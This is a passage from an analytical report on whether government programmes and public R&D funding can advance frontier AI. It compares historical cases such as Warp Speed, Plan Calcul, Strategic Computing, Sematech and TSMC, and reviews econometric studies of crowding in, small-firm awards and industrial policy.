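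Warp Speed therefore deserves little credit for inventing Pfizer's vaccine, but it contributed more clearly to production. The government took on the financial risk of large-scale manufacturing while some trials were still running, so that doses would be ready on approval. Suppose a company would normally wait for its trial results and then need six months to build up production. Starting early saves up to six months, but the doses are wasted if the vaccine fails. A single company might take that risk on its own candidate, whereas the government spread it over six candidates.

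### Programmes that fell short of their aim

France launched the Plan Calcul in 1966, after General Electric had taken control of the main French computer maker, Bull, and the US government had blocked the sale of a supercomputer to the French nuclear programme. The French government merged several smaller firms into a national champion, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique, and steered public orders to it. The company had to compete with IBM, which had spent about $5 billion on its System/360 computers and was selling them around the world. Its alliance with Siemens and Philips collapsed in 1975, when the French government merged it with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

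Britain had a similar experience with International Computers Limited, which the government helped create through a merger in 1968 and Japan's Fujitsu took over in 1990. Thierer and Haaland's sceptical review for a free-market research centre, *Does the United States Need a More Targeted Industrial Policy* (2021), treats Europe's national champions in general as failures. The Plan Calcul left France with a public computer science institute that still exists, but the plan never threatened IBM's lead.

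Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer that would reason with stored knowledge. It chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them, and it planned to run many such deductions at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project spent about ¥54 billion, or $417 million, over 11 years and employed around 100 young engineers. Its researchers built five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* calls the resulting system the world's fastest computer for this kind of reasoning.

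The Fifth Generation project led a field with few competitors. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software, and for its gains from parallelism. But customers were buying ordinary computers, which were getting faster every year. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the project's yearly spending at under 1% of what the electronics and communications industry spent on research. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) credits the project with improving Japan's computing infrastructure but finds that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade.

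Roland and Shiman mainly study Strategic Computing, an American programme that Congress saw partly as an answer to Japan. Between 1983 and 1993 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for risky research, spent an extra $1 billion pursuing machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted a broad base of better chips, computer designs and AI software. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that "technology base" would mean little to outsiders and that the agency had to promise specific results by specific dates. He offered the Army robotic vehicles, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant and the Navy battle-planning software.

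DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The Navy got two working planning systems, and the programme met or beat its goals in speech recognition and language processing. Some people said a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in those years. But computer vision and expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, did not advance far enough to support the promised machines. Budget cuts and rapid turnover of managers also hurt the programme. DARPA eventually dropped the goal of machine intelligence and moved the effort into high-performance computing.

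Private firms overtook parts of this work too. DARPA supplied researchers with specialised AI computers just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations. A later version of Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving vehicle took to the road running on a laptop unrelated to the programme.

### Two mixed cases in the chip industry

In 1987 fourteen American chip makers, alarmed by their shrinking market share, formed a research consortium called Sematech, to which the government contributed $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used company accounts to test whether membership committed firms to spend more on research that would benefit the whole industry, and whether it let them share work that each had been doing separately.

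They found that members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the second idea. The government contributed $100 million, so the industry's total research budget fell by about $200 million. The industry may still have done as much research as before. If five companies each spend $20 million on the same experiment and then agree to run it once, they learn as much and save $80 million. But firms that save money by sharing have a good reason to do it without a subsidy, so the finding weakens the case for public funding.

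The estimate is uncertain. *SEMATECH Revisited*, published by the National Academies, describes the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. Federal auditors concluded in 1992 that such a consortium could help an American industry improve its technological position, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*. American chip makers recovered in the early 1990s, but demand for Intel's processors was booming at the time, so it is hard to say how much Sematech contributed. Clark, in *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy*, notes that some of the equipment makers Sematech supported went out of business within a few years.

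Taiwan had a more modest aim but a far bigger result. Its state research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976. In 1987 the government founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to build on that work, taking about 48% of the shares. The Dutch company Philips took about 28%, and officials pressed reluctant local investors to buy the rest. TSMC's technology was behind Intel's, but it made up for this by manufacturing only chips that other firms designed. Established producers made chips for other firms mainly to fill spare capacity.

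The policy aimed to catch up with the leading chipmakers, which took about thirty years. TSMC moved ahead around 2018, when it began mass-producing a new generation of chips while Intel's equivalent was late. By then the state held only about 6% of the company, and TSMC paid for new factories largely from its sales to firms such as Apple. Taiwan now makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, by Clark's figure, including the processors that Nvidia sells for AI. So a policy that began well behind the frontier may have advanced it decades later, through a firm that private customers had paid to improve. Nobody in 1987 could reasonably have included this effect in a cost-benefit analysis.

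### The grants behind neural networks

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Public money supported them from early on. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It also helped fund the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularised backpropagation, the procedure developers still use to work out how each connection should change.

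Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, CIFAR funded a programme he led, at roughly half a million dollars a year, for a small group of researchers who still believed in them, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two graphics chips made for video games. Google bought their company within months.

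Few companies were competing with these researchers in the lean years. The most notable exception was Bell Labs, where LeCun built networks that read handwritten cheques. Strategic Computing, DARPA's big programme of the 1980s, did not back neural networks consistently either. Roland and Shiman record that interest in them influenced the programme for a time but faded before it ended. DARPA spent about $1 billion and put much of its hope in expert systems, while neural networks, the approach that won, survived on grants a tiny fraction of that size.

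CIFAR's grants may have advanced the AI frontier more per dollar than any programme described here, because they kept a few people working on an idea that had no commercial demand. But 26 years passed between the backpropagation paper and the contest, and the result also depended on fast chips and large collections of labelled images that CIFAR had not paid for. This history gives a minister little reason to expect similar grants to produce a lead within five years.

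### What separates the successes from the failures

State programmes with similar budgets have had different results. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the energy research that the United States funded after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Between 1975 and 1980 that research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average, but observers have generally judged it less successful. Its managers had to pursue secure supplies, commercial viability and a cleaner environment at once, and private buyers had to want the result.

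The comparison suggests that a clear target matters, such as a bomb that either explodes or does not. But a clear target is not enough, since Strategic Computing had definite products with deadlines and missed most of them. A target may also look clearer afterwards than it did at the time. NASA listed four goals for Apollo besides landing on the Moon, including "preeminence in space", which no test could confirm. The neural network grants had no target.

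**Having the science largely in hand** explains more. Roland and Shiman argue that a government can plan a complex system such as the Apollo spacecraft when all the components are "in hand or within reach", but that research is different because the components still have to be invented. Strategic Computing needed machines that could see, and planning did not produce them. The Manhattan Project fits this rule less well, since Groves was building a plant around a barrier that did not yet exist. But the physics was well established, and his wartime budget let him pay for several methods in case one failed, whereas a government with less money would have had to pick one.

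**The state was the main buyer** for the bomb, the Moon landing and the early chips, and Warp Speed bought vaccines for the whole country. TSMC is the exception, because its customers were private firms, many of them abroad. Government buying is not sufficient either, as the later history of military chips shows. The armed forces' share of American semiconductor sales fell from half in 1960 to about 10% in 1979, and manufacturers began designing for other customers. The Pentagon responded in 1979 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, which cost about $1 billion. Intel stayed out, partly because it feared that security rules would restrict its sales. IBM produced a working chip from the programme's most advanced phase in 1988, but by then only one aircraft was receiving chips from the earlier phase, because managers of other weapons were reluctant to risk untried parts. The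 programme may have advanced the laboratory frontier a little, but it did not restore the Pentagon's influence over the industry.

**No private effort of similar size** competed with the atomic bomb programme. The Plan Calcul's champion had to compete with IBM, which helps to explain why the plan failed. Warp Speed could help even though large drug companies were already racing each other, because it paid for hundreds of millions of doses of vaccines that might not work, which the companies were less willing to make themselves. TSMC also faced much larger rivals, and it avoided competing with them directly by starting in a business they had neglected. So a government can add something to a large private industry if it finds a gap, but that is harder than outspending a small one.

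### Which of these conditions hold for AI

A government could set a clear target by ordering a training run of a given size by a given date, much as Berg and Ho imagine. But that may be the wrong target, because it specifies an input, and nobody can say in advance exactly what the resulting model will be able to do. "Leading the world in AI" is a vaguer goal, closer to preeminence in space than to a landing on the Moon.

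AI science is more advanced than it was in 1983. Developers know that more compute has generally produced better models, so a larger training run is partly an engineering problem like those the Manhattan Project solved. But some recent progress came from new ideas, such as reasoning models, which no one can schedule the way they schedule construction.

Firms and consumers, not governments, pay for most AI, so defence ministries are in roughly the position the American military was in in the chip market at the end of the 1970s. They could still be the main buyers of systems with no civilian use, and a large order might speed those up. It is much less likely to speed up the general-purpose models those systems would run on.

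Private companies are competing to build frontier AI, whereas the atomic bomb was such a clear case because it had no private competition. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion in one quarter. At that rate, the company spends more in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. Strategic Computing's budget for a decade would cover about nine days of that spending, or perhaps a month after adjusting for inflation.

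Operation Warp Speed is the closest parallel for a government that still wants to contribute. The government would look for a risk that developers refuse to take and pay them to take it. The leading AI companies are already building data centres years ahead of the revenue that would pay for them, so there are fewer such risks than there were with vaccines. There would be more if investors became less willing to fund this construction.

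### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

Historians choose which programmes to write about after they know how the programmes ended. Suppose that governments run 100 programmes and 10 succeed. If historians describe nine of the successes and only nine of the 90 failures, someone who reads all 18 histories will conclude that half of the programmes worked, when the true rate was 10%. Thierer and Haaland fairly accuse supporters of industrial policy of emphasising successes and ignoring failures, but a catalogue of Europe's failed champions makes success look rarer than it is.

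This also weakens the list of conditions. It comes from fewer than a dozen cases, and the Manhattan Project and Apollo are among them because they worked. There may be a forgotten programme that had a clear target, sound science, a state buyer and no rivals, and still produced nothing. Knowing the outcome can also bias the descriptions, since it is easy to judge that the science was "in hand" once the thing has been built.

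A fair count would start from a list of programmes chosen without regard to how they turned out. AIP reported in 1994 that the Congressional Research Service had examined 30 large federal science projects begun in the previous 15 years, some finished, some still going and some cancelled. The estimated cost of every cancelled project had risen sharply. Such a list can show how often big projects are completed, but a completed project may still not advance the frontier.

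Roland and Shiman suggest a failure rate of perhaps 85% for DARPA. The figure is rough, because they also found that agencies promise what they must to win funding and tend to obscure their failures. Even if it is right, the money may have been well spent. DARPA also paid for the network that grew into the internet, and a few results of that kind could cover the cost of many cancelled projects.

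## Natural experiments on public research money

Economists can avoid the bias in histories of famous programmes by studying natural experiments, in which some firms, places or fields received public money and similar ones did not, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. The outcomes of those that received none show roughly what would have happened without the money. American and European research spending has produced several such experiments, from wartime radar research to grants for small energy firms.

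### The wartime laboratories and the space race

Before 1940 the US government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee of scientists to work on military problems, and in 1941 he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The office bought research from universities and companies on radar, rockets, penicillin and dozens of other subjects. By mid-1946 it had spent over $536 million, as Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*.

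The same two economists published their main statistical study, *America, Jump-Started*, in 2023. They matched over 2,200 OSRD contracts with patent records and compared technology clusters, each one a field of technology in a particular county. Clusters in which OSRD had paid for twice as large a share of patents in the 1940s had 30% more patents by 1970, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF, *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023).

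Patenting in the clusters favoured by wartime research funding surged during the war, fell back to its old level and only then began a long rise, according to *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of an earlier version of the study. In *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), an American Economic Association interview with both economists, Gross gives the example of Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory. Patenting there roughly doubled during the war, dropped back and then grew, while patenting in the state's other counties stayed fairly flat.

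OSRD did not award contracts at random. Ten states received about 90% of the money, and the later growth appeared mainly in counties that already patented heavily in the same fields. Gross argues that these places were ahead before the war but were not growing faster than others. That addresses their head start, but federally funded research centres then grew up in the same clusters, so some of the effect in 1970 may come from later public money. Gross and Sampat also found that by 1970 American patenting in OSRD's fields was over 50% higher than in Britain and France, but the war had damaged both countries, which makes them a poor comparison.

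The space race gives a less encouraging result. NASA also chose capable contractors, so a simple comparison would credit its spending with growth that would have happened anyway. To avoid this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needed, regardless of what NASA bought. They searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies to find the industries in each county that were ready for space work before the space race began. They then used manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992 to compare these industries with others before and after the money arrived.

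Kantor said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50% in employment, output and capital relative to the rest. But neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties gained measurably. The contractors grew without becoming much more productive.

In the abstract of Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft, the programme had "meaningful economic effects" on the space industries, but in the published abstract it had "only modest economic effects". The draft estimated that a dollar of NASA contracts raised manufacturing output by about $1.60, much like other government spending. Florida State University, Kantor's employer, puts the final figure at about 30 cents, against 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The fivefold drop is a reason not to rely on either number, though neither version found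 productivity gains. Kantor and Whalley also cautioned in the draft that their estimates probably understated spillovers, because the estimates left out NASA's own research centres, universities, foreign countries and everything outside manufacturing.

Part of the conflict between the two studies comes from what they measured. Gross and Sampat counted patents and jobs, and Kantor and Whalley also found more of both in the favoured industries. But Kantor and Whalley found no gain in productivity, and the published summaries of the wartime study do not report productivity. The circumstances also differed. OSRD began when there was almost no federal research money, and it paid for new fields such as microwave radar. NASA's engineers, in Kantor's account, "cobbled together ideas that were already existing". Kantor concludes that basic science spreads further than applied projects, but Sampat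 points out that OSRD's work was applied too. One war and one space race are too few cases to show which difference mattered.

Kantor also says that the space programme sped up the development of those existing ideas. He means it as a criticism, because this did little for growth. But a government that wants to reach a frontier sooner would be satisfied with that result. A programme could bring a technology forward by years without changing the productivity figures.

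### Defence research and private spending

Studies of single programmes cannot show whether companies generally spend more or less on research when the state spends more. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. Because governments do not choose which industries to fund at random, they used changes in defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, to estimate the effect of public funding.

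Their method divides each country's defence research budget among industries in the same proportions as the American budget. Suppose aerospace gets 40% of American defence research funding and textiles get 1%. If the French defence research budget rises by $100 million, the method predicts $40 million more for French aerospace and $1 million more for textiles, however French officials divide the money. If private research in French aerospace then grows faster than these industries' usual trends would suggest, the defence money is the likely cause.

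Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023) found crowding in, meaning that public research money increased private research. In the 2019 version, they estimated that 10% more public money led to 4.3% more private research, and in the published article they put the figure at 5 to 6%. According to the 2019 version, the American aerospace industry received about $3.0 billion of defence research money in 2002, which led to roughly $1.6 billion of additional private research, or 54 cents for each public dollar. The number of research staff grew and their wages rose only a little, which conflicts with Goolsbee's finding. Moretti and colleagues suggest that researchers can move between industries and countries, so one industry can hire more of them without a large pay rise.

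The main threat to the result is that a war also makes companies expect larger weapons orders, which may lead them to do more research. Moretti and colleagues ran several checks, such as controlling for non-research military spending, and concluded that expected orders were not a major source of error. Their productivity results are weaker. In the industry data, raising defence research by one percentage point of an industry's output would lift yearly productivity growth from, say, 2% to 2.1%. In the French data, the equivalent estimates were too imprecise to use.

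Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, study the whole American economy from 1948 to 2021. They reviewed every significant change in the research budgets of five federal bodies, including the Defense Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept those whose motives seemed unrelated to anything else that affects innovation. They then followed the economy for 15 years after each of these changes.

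When non-defence budgets rose enough to add 1% to the government's stock of research, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, with the clearest effects after eight to 15 years. Part of that gain came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. After subtracting their effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1% more non-defence research capital raises output by about 0.06%. This capital averaged 3.9% of GDP, so 1% of it is 0.039% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a return of roughly 150% a year, or about $1.50 of extra output each year per dollar of capital. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 140 to 210%, a narrower range than the 150 to 300% in an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D*.

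Defence research showed no lasting productivity gain within 15 years, but the estimate is too imprecise to be much evidence of no effect. The non-defence result is also less certain without NASA, whose budgets provide some of the largest changes in the data. When Fieldhouse and Mertens exclude NASA and estimate defence and non-defence separately, the non-defence estimate hardly changes but is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

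Both studies find that companies first respond to defence money by spending more on research. In the American data, private research capital rose by as much as 85 cents per defence dollar after about five years, then fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Moretti and colleagues relate private research to public money in the previous year, so their estimates would capture the rise but not the later fall. Non-defence money raised private research capital by at most 20 cents per dollar.

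Fieldhouse and Mertens offer several reasons why defence research might spread less. Much of it is secret, and it goes mainly to developing products, which took up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar, while non-defence money paid for more basic research. Its benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. The wartime evidence gives some support to that last reason, since OSRD paid for military research and its clusters were still pulling ahead 25 years later.

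Studies also disagree about NASA's effect on productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that changes in its budget raised national productivity about as much as other non-defence changes did, whereas Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gain around its contractors. They could both be right, because if an idea from a NASA contractor spreads across the whole country, it helps the comparison counties just as much, and a comparison between counties misses the gain. National data would include it, but they cover one country's history, in which the largest NASA budget changes came within a few years of each other.

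### Spillovers to other countries

Moretti and colleagues also found that public research money in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. When an American defence build-up puts more money into chemicals research, for instance, German chemical companies spend more of their own. They may be learning from the American work or trying to keep up with American rivals. The finding makes it less likely that American research grew only by hiring away German researchers, which would have left German companies with fewer people to do research.

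The foreign response can therefore shrink the funding country's lead while speeding up the industry worldwide. The study covers members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich countries that trade heavily with each other, so a strategic rival such as China could respond differently.

### Small awards to small firms

The clearest natural experiments come from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, under which American agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small firms. A firm first competes for an award of about $150,000 to test an idea, and winners can then apply for about $1 million to develop it. At the Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants in each contest without knowing how many will win. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are therefore very similar, except that only those above it get the money. Comparing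 them is called a regression discontinuity design.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, applied this method to the Energy Department's contests. A first-stage award about doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to her 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. The effect was stronger for firms short of money. Her later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), found that winning also raised a firm's employment by about 19%. Winners' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250% from an average of 12.

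The second-stage award did much less. It doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, but it was nearly seven times as large as the first-stage award, which produced about ten times as many per dollar. The larger award had no significant effect on jobs or revenue, and its effect on patents weakened when Howell included firms that had won before. Too few firms applied for her to compare those just above and below a cutoff, so she compared all winners with all losers. That method tends to overstate an award's effect, which makes the weak result more convincing.

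In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER review of her own research, Howell explains part of the difference. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and those that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The second-stage rules also excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. The larger award therefore went disproportionately to firms that private investors had not funded.

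*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways the Air Force asked firms for ideas. In conventional contests, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open contests, where firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Among 2,283 firms that had never won such an award, winning an open contest raised the chance of a later, ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points.

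Winning a conventional contest had no positive effect on any of these. It did make a firm more likely to win further small-business awards, so the programme kept funding the same insiders. The drone maker Anduril won its first government contract through an open contest in 2019 and had at least $756 million in defence contracts by 2023.

Open awards did better even among firms that had previously entered conventional contests, so the gap probably isn't explained entirely by open contests attracting younger firms, many of them in places like Silicon Valley. Conventional awards also did better when the topic was vaguer. However, this evidence comes from one military service and a few years of results. National Academies reviewers found that these programmes work, but differently from agency to agency, according to *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* in Issues in Science and Technology.

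The venture capital results have another limit. If investors had a fixed amount to spend on energy startups, an award might have drawn money to the winner that would otherwise have gone to a rival, changing which firms grew without adding to total research.

### Medical research, where companies already spend the most

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimates the effect of NIH funding on patents between 1980 and 2012. The NIH scores grant applications and funds them in order of score until the budget runs out. Near the cutoff, some combinations of disease and scientific method get a few more grants than expected and others a few fewer, largely by luck, and the paper bases its estimate on these differences. Private money was plentiful in this industry. In 2008, drug, biotechnology and device companies paid for 59% of American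 medical research, and the NIH for 28%.

They found that $10 million more in grants led to 2.7 more private patents. The figure was 3.1 in a 2015 NBER summary and 2.3 in another version of the working paper, so it depends somewhat on method, but it was positive each time. The gain is net of crowding out, because they also counted private patents in related areas that did not cite any publicly funded work, where companies might have cut back their own research. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so an evaluation of only the intended disease would have missed them.

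The patents are weak evidence because a few are worth a great deal and most are worth little. The study also does not show that any drug reached patients earlier.

### What the measurements leave out

None of these studies measured how early a technology arrived. A patent count could rise because a field reached its next breakthrough two years sooner, or because companies filed more minor improvements after a breakthrough that came on schedule. Jobs and sales can rise just because companies catch up with the leaders in their field, and productivity can rise because existing technology spreads.

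Patents can rise while openness falls, so counting only patents can make a funding cut look helpful. Howell's review describes a study she did with Babina and others of researchers at 22 universities who lost federal funding. Their chance of appearing as an inventor on a patent doubled, but they published less, especially basic and highly cited work, and their chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved. This was partly because companies replaced the government as funders and kept the results for themselves.

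Fieldhouse and Mertens found more valuable patents seven to 13 years after a rise in non-defence budgets, and the increase in new science and engineering doctorates peaked after about ten. A government that wants a better AI model by 2028 can learn little from effects this slow. The studies of small firms show faster results, but they compare a firm that won $150,000 for an unproven idea with another small firm. The award can look successful even if neither firm is near the frontier.

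### Does crowding in carry over to AI?

Moretti and colleagues give three reasons why public money can raise private spending. It can cover fixed costs, such as a laboratory that later projects also use. It can fund firms that cannot borrow. And it can lead to ideas that make other companies' research more worthwhile.

The first two reasons fit young firms and poorly funded fields much better than leading AI developers. OSRD could build up laboratories that hardly existed, whereas today's leading developers already own or rent enormous data centres. In Howell's data, each award a firm had already won reduced the effect of another on its patents by about 20%. She also concludes that awards from both the Energy Department and the Air Force seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. A company that can raise billions of dollars is far more like those firms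 than like a first-time applicant.

Tax credits for people who invest their own money in startups increased the number of such investments by about 18% but did not appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs, according to research in Howell's review. Howell and her colleagues found that professional investors respond less to a tax credit as the largest possible payoffs grow. One investor told them, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." People who finance frontier AI are betting on some of the largest payoffs in business, so a modest subsidy is unlikely to change their decisions.

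The third reason holds up better. The NIH result comes from an industry where companies already spent more than the government, yet public grants still produced a net gain. About two thirds of NIH money pays for basic research, which companies tend to neglect, so the grants duplicated little of the companies' own work. Public funding for basic AI research at universities could have a similar effect. A grant towards a developer's next training run is different because the developer already wants to pay for it.

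The percentages do not carry over to frontier AI. Suppose governments spend $1 on it for every $100 that companies spend. If 10% more public money brought 5% more private money, an extra 10 cents from the state would bring in $5, or $50 for each public dollar, which is not credible. The estimate averages over countries where governments paid for anything from under 2% to over 15% of business research, and there is no reason to expect it to hold where the public share is tiny.

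Estimates of the extra private spending per public dollar are safer to apply to AI, and range from 20 cents for American non-defence research to 54 cents for aerospace. If AI companies responded similarly, the 10% addition to frontier compute in the earlier formula would gain 1.5 to 1.9 months, compared with 1.2 months if private spending did not change. Even this may be too high, because the aerospace figure comes from an industry that sells a large share of its output to the government, whereas AI companies sell mostly to private customers.

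## Statistical studies of subsidies, protection and favoured firms

Governments also support whole industries with cheap loans, production subsidies, tariffs and help for exporters. Economists have measured how these policies affected patents, productivity and output. Most of the industries they studied were behind the world leaders when the support began, so the results are better evidence about catching up than about advancing the frontier.

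### A worldwide test with patents

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran the broadest test in *Shaping Innovation* (Baquié, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They combined patent records with a database of government measures that affect foreign businesses. Their data cover 177 countries and 31 manufacturing sectors from 2009 to 2019. They counted the protectionist industrial policies in each sector, mostly subsidies and export incentives, and tracked patent applications for four years after the number rose.

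In a simple comparison, one more policy is associated with about 0.18% more patent applications from domestic inventors a year later. But patents in those sectors were already rising before the policy, which suggests that governments were picking sectors that were already doing well.

To correct for this, Baquié and colleagues use retaliation as an instrumental variable, the outside factor described earlier. When one country protects its industries, its political opponents often respond with protection of their own. For Indian steel, for example, they measure how far each other country is from India politically, using votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and give more distant countries larger weights. They then multiply each country's weight by the number of protectionist policies it added that year in sectors other than steel, and add up the results. If there are two other countries,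 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and they add 8 and 4 policies, the instrument is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

One regression uses this number to predict how many policies India adds in steel, and a second relates Indian steel patents to that prediction. This should exclude policies that India adopted because its steelmakers were already inventing quickly. The method assumes that foreign policies in other sectors affect Indian steel patents only by provoking India to retaliate.

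The way the instrument is calculated weakens that assumption. The study compares sectors within the same country and year, which removes anything that all Indian sectors have in common. Suppose a single opponent adds 12 policies, 5 of them in steel and 1 in chemicals. The instrument is then 7 for steel and 11 for chemicals, and the two differ only because the opponent added more policies in steel than in chemicals. The estimate therefore depends on foreign policies in the same sector, which could affect Indian patents directly, for example by closing an export market. Baquié and colleagues remove whatever affects a sector equally in every country, and their results hold when they leave out China, the United States and Germany, but direct effects could still bias the estimate.

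On average, an extra protectionist policy had no significant effect on domestic inventors' patent applications within four years. Applications from foreign inventors rose by 1.4% per policy in the first two years, and then the effect faded. Foreign inventors are unlikely to have invented much in that time. Baquié and colleagues think they hurried to file existing inventions in the country, to protect them or to keep access to the market. The rise came mainly in emerging and developing economies, so the policies may have spread existing technology there rather than led to new inventions. Liberalising policies, mostly cuts in import barriers, were each associated with 4% more foreign applications after four years, but again with no significant change in domestic ones.

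The study counts policies and ignores their size, so a $10 million grant is treated the same as a $10 billion programme. The database also leaves out purely domestic measures and local government policies, which matter a great deal in China. Rich countries adopted most of their protectionist policies after 2017, so the study has at most two years in which to detect an effect. The instrument captures only policies adopted in retaliation, which may be worse planned than others.

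Studies of other outcomes find small gains. A chapter in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025), which covers 58 countries and includes services, found that one more measure of direct support, such as a grant or tax break, was associated with 0.5% more value added in the industry after three years. Total factor productivity, which is the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, was 0.3% higher. These industries normally grew by 6.5% a year and their productivity by about 4%, so each gain equals roughly one month of ordinary growth. The chapter does not claim that the support caused the gains. A model of the whole economy in the IMF's *Industrial Policy Can Lift Productivity—but Comes With Risks and Trade-offs* (2025) suggests that support also harms other industries, which lose resources to the favoured ones, shrink and become less productive. Arias, Georgieva and colleagues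 (2026), in *A New Wave of Industrial Policy in Asia-Pacific*, also found small and short-lived effects on trade and firms.

### The infant-industry exception

Baquié and colleagues found that protectionist policies for young, or "infant", industries were followed by about 1% more domestic patent applications after two years. Policies for low-carbon technologies, many of which are also young, were followed by about 0.7% more after three years.

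An infant industry here is one whose firms are younger and carry more debt than the country's average. The definition also depends on how far the industry is from the world's most productive firms, but *Shaping Innovation* is inconsistent about the direction. Its introduction describes these industries as being at the frontier, whereas its data section requires an above-average distance from it. The IMF chapter had the same problem until November 2025, when the IMF corrected a note from "above-average distance" to "below-average distance". The chapter's main text also describes the industries as relatively close to the frontier. Below-average distance is probably the intended meaning, although it is not certain that *Shaping Innovation* applied it.

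The statistical evidence is also weaker for infant industries. Governments seldom support them in retaliation, so the instrument based on retaliation does not work, and Baquié and colleagues use a simple comparison instead. They argue that this comparison is credible because patents in these industries were not already rising before the policies.

The exception measures closeness to the frontier relative to a country's other industries, so an infant industry could qualify while years behind the world leaders. It therefore fits AI less well than it first seems to, even though AI is a young industry near the frontier with a growing need to borrow. The technical annex, the IMF's *Industrial Policy* (2025), gives examples from the chapter's data. They include advertising agencies, phone shops and companies that rent out office machines in rich countries, and ceramic tile makers and road haulage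 in emerging economies. None of these resembles a developer training a model that nobody has trained before.

The shortage of finance described earlier, which a subsidy can relieve, probably explains the exception. The IMF chapter supports this explanation, since one more subsidised loan or similar measure was associated with 0.5% more value added in infant industries but 1.2% less in mature ones. In AI, a shortage of finance affects startups much more than the leading developers, so a subsidy that relieved it would usually help a follower.

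### South Korea's heavy industry drive

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) is the most favourable study of a whole industrial programme. It examines South Korea's drive to build heavy and chemical industries from 1973 to 1979. President Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea, which had no arms industry, feared an invasion from the North. The government chose six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It supported them mainly through "policy loans", which had interest rates about five percentage points below the benchmark and made up half of all domestic lending.

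Lane used difference-in-differences to compare the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before and after 1973. Output in the targeted industries grew over 100% more, and labour productivity was more than 15% higher. To check whether heavy industry was simply growing everywhere, he also compared Korea's exports with other countries'. For example, if heavy industry gained 30 points on light industry in Korea and 10 points abroad, he would attribute 20 points to the policy. Korea's targeted exports still showed a relative gain, which continued to grow after the drive ended.

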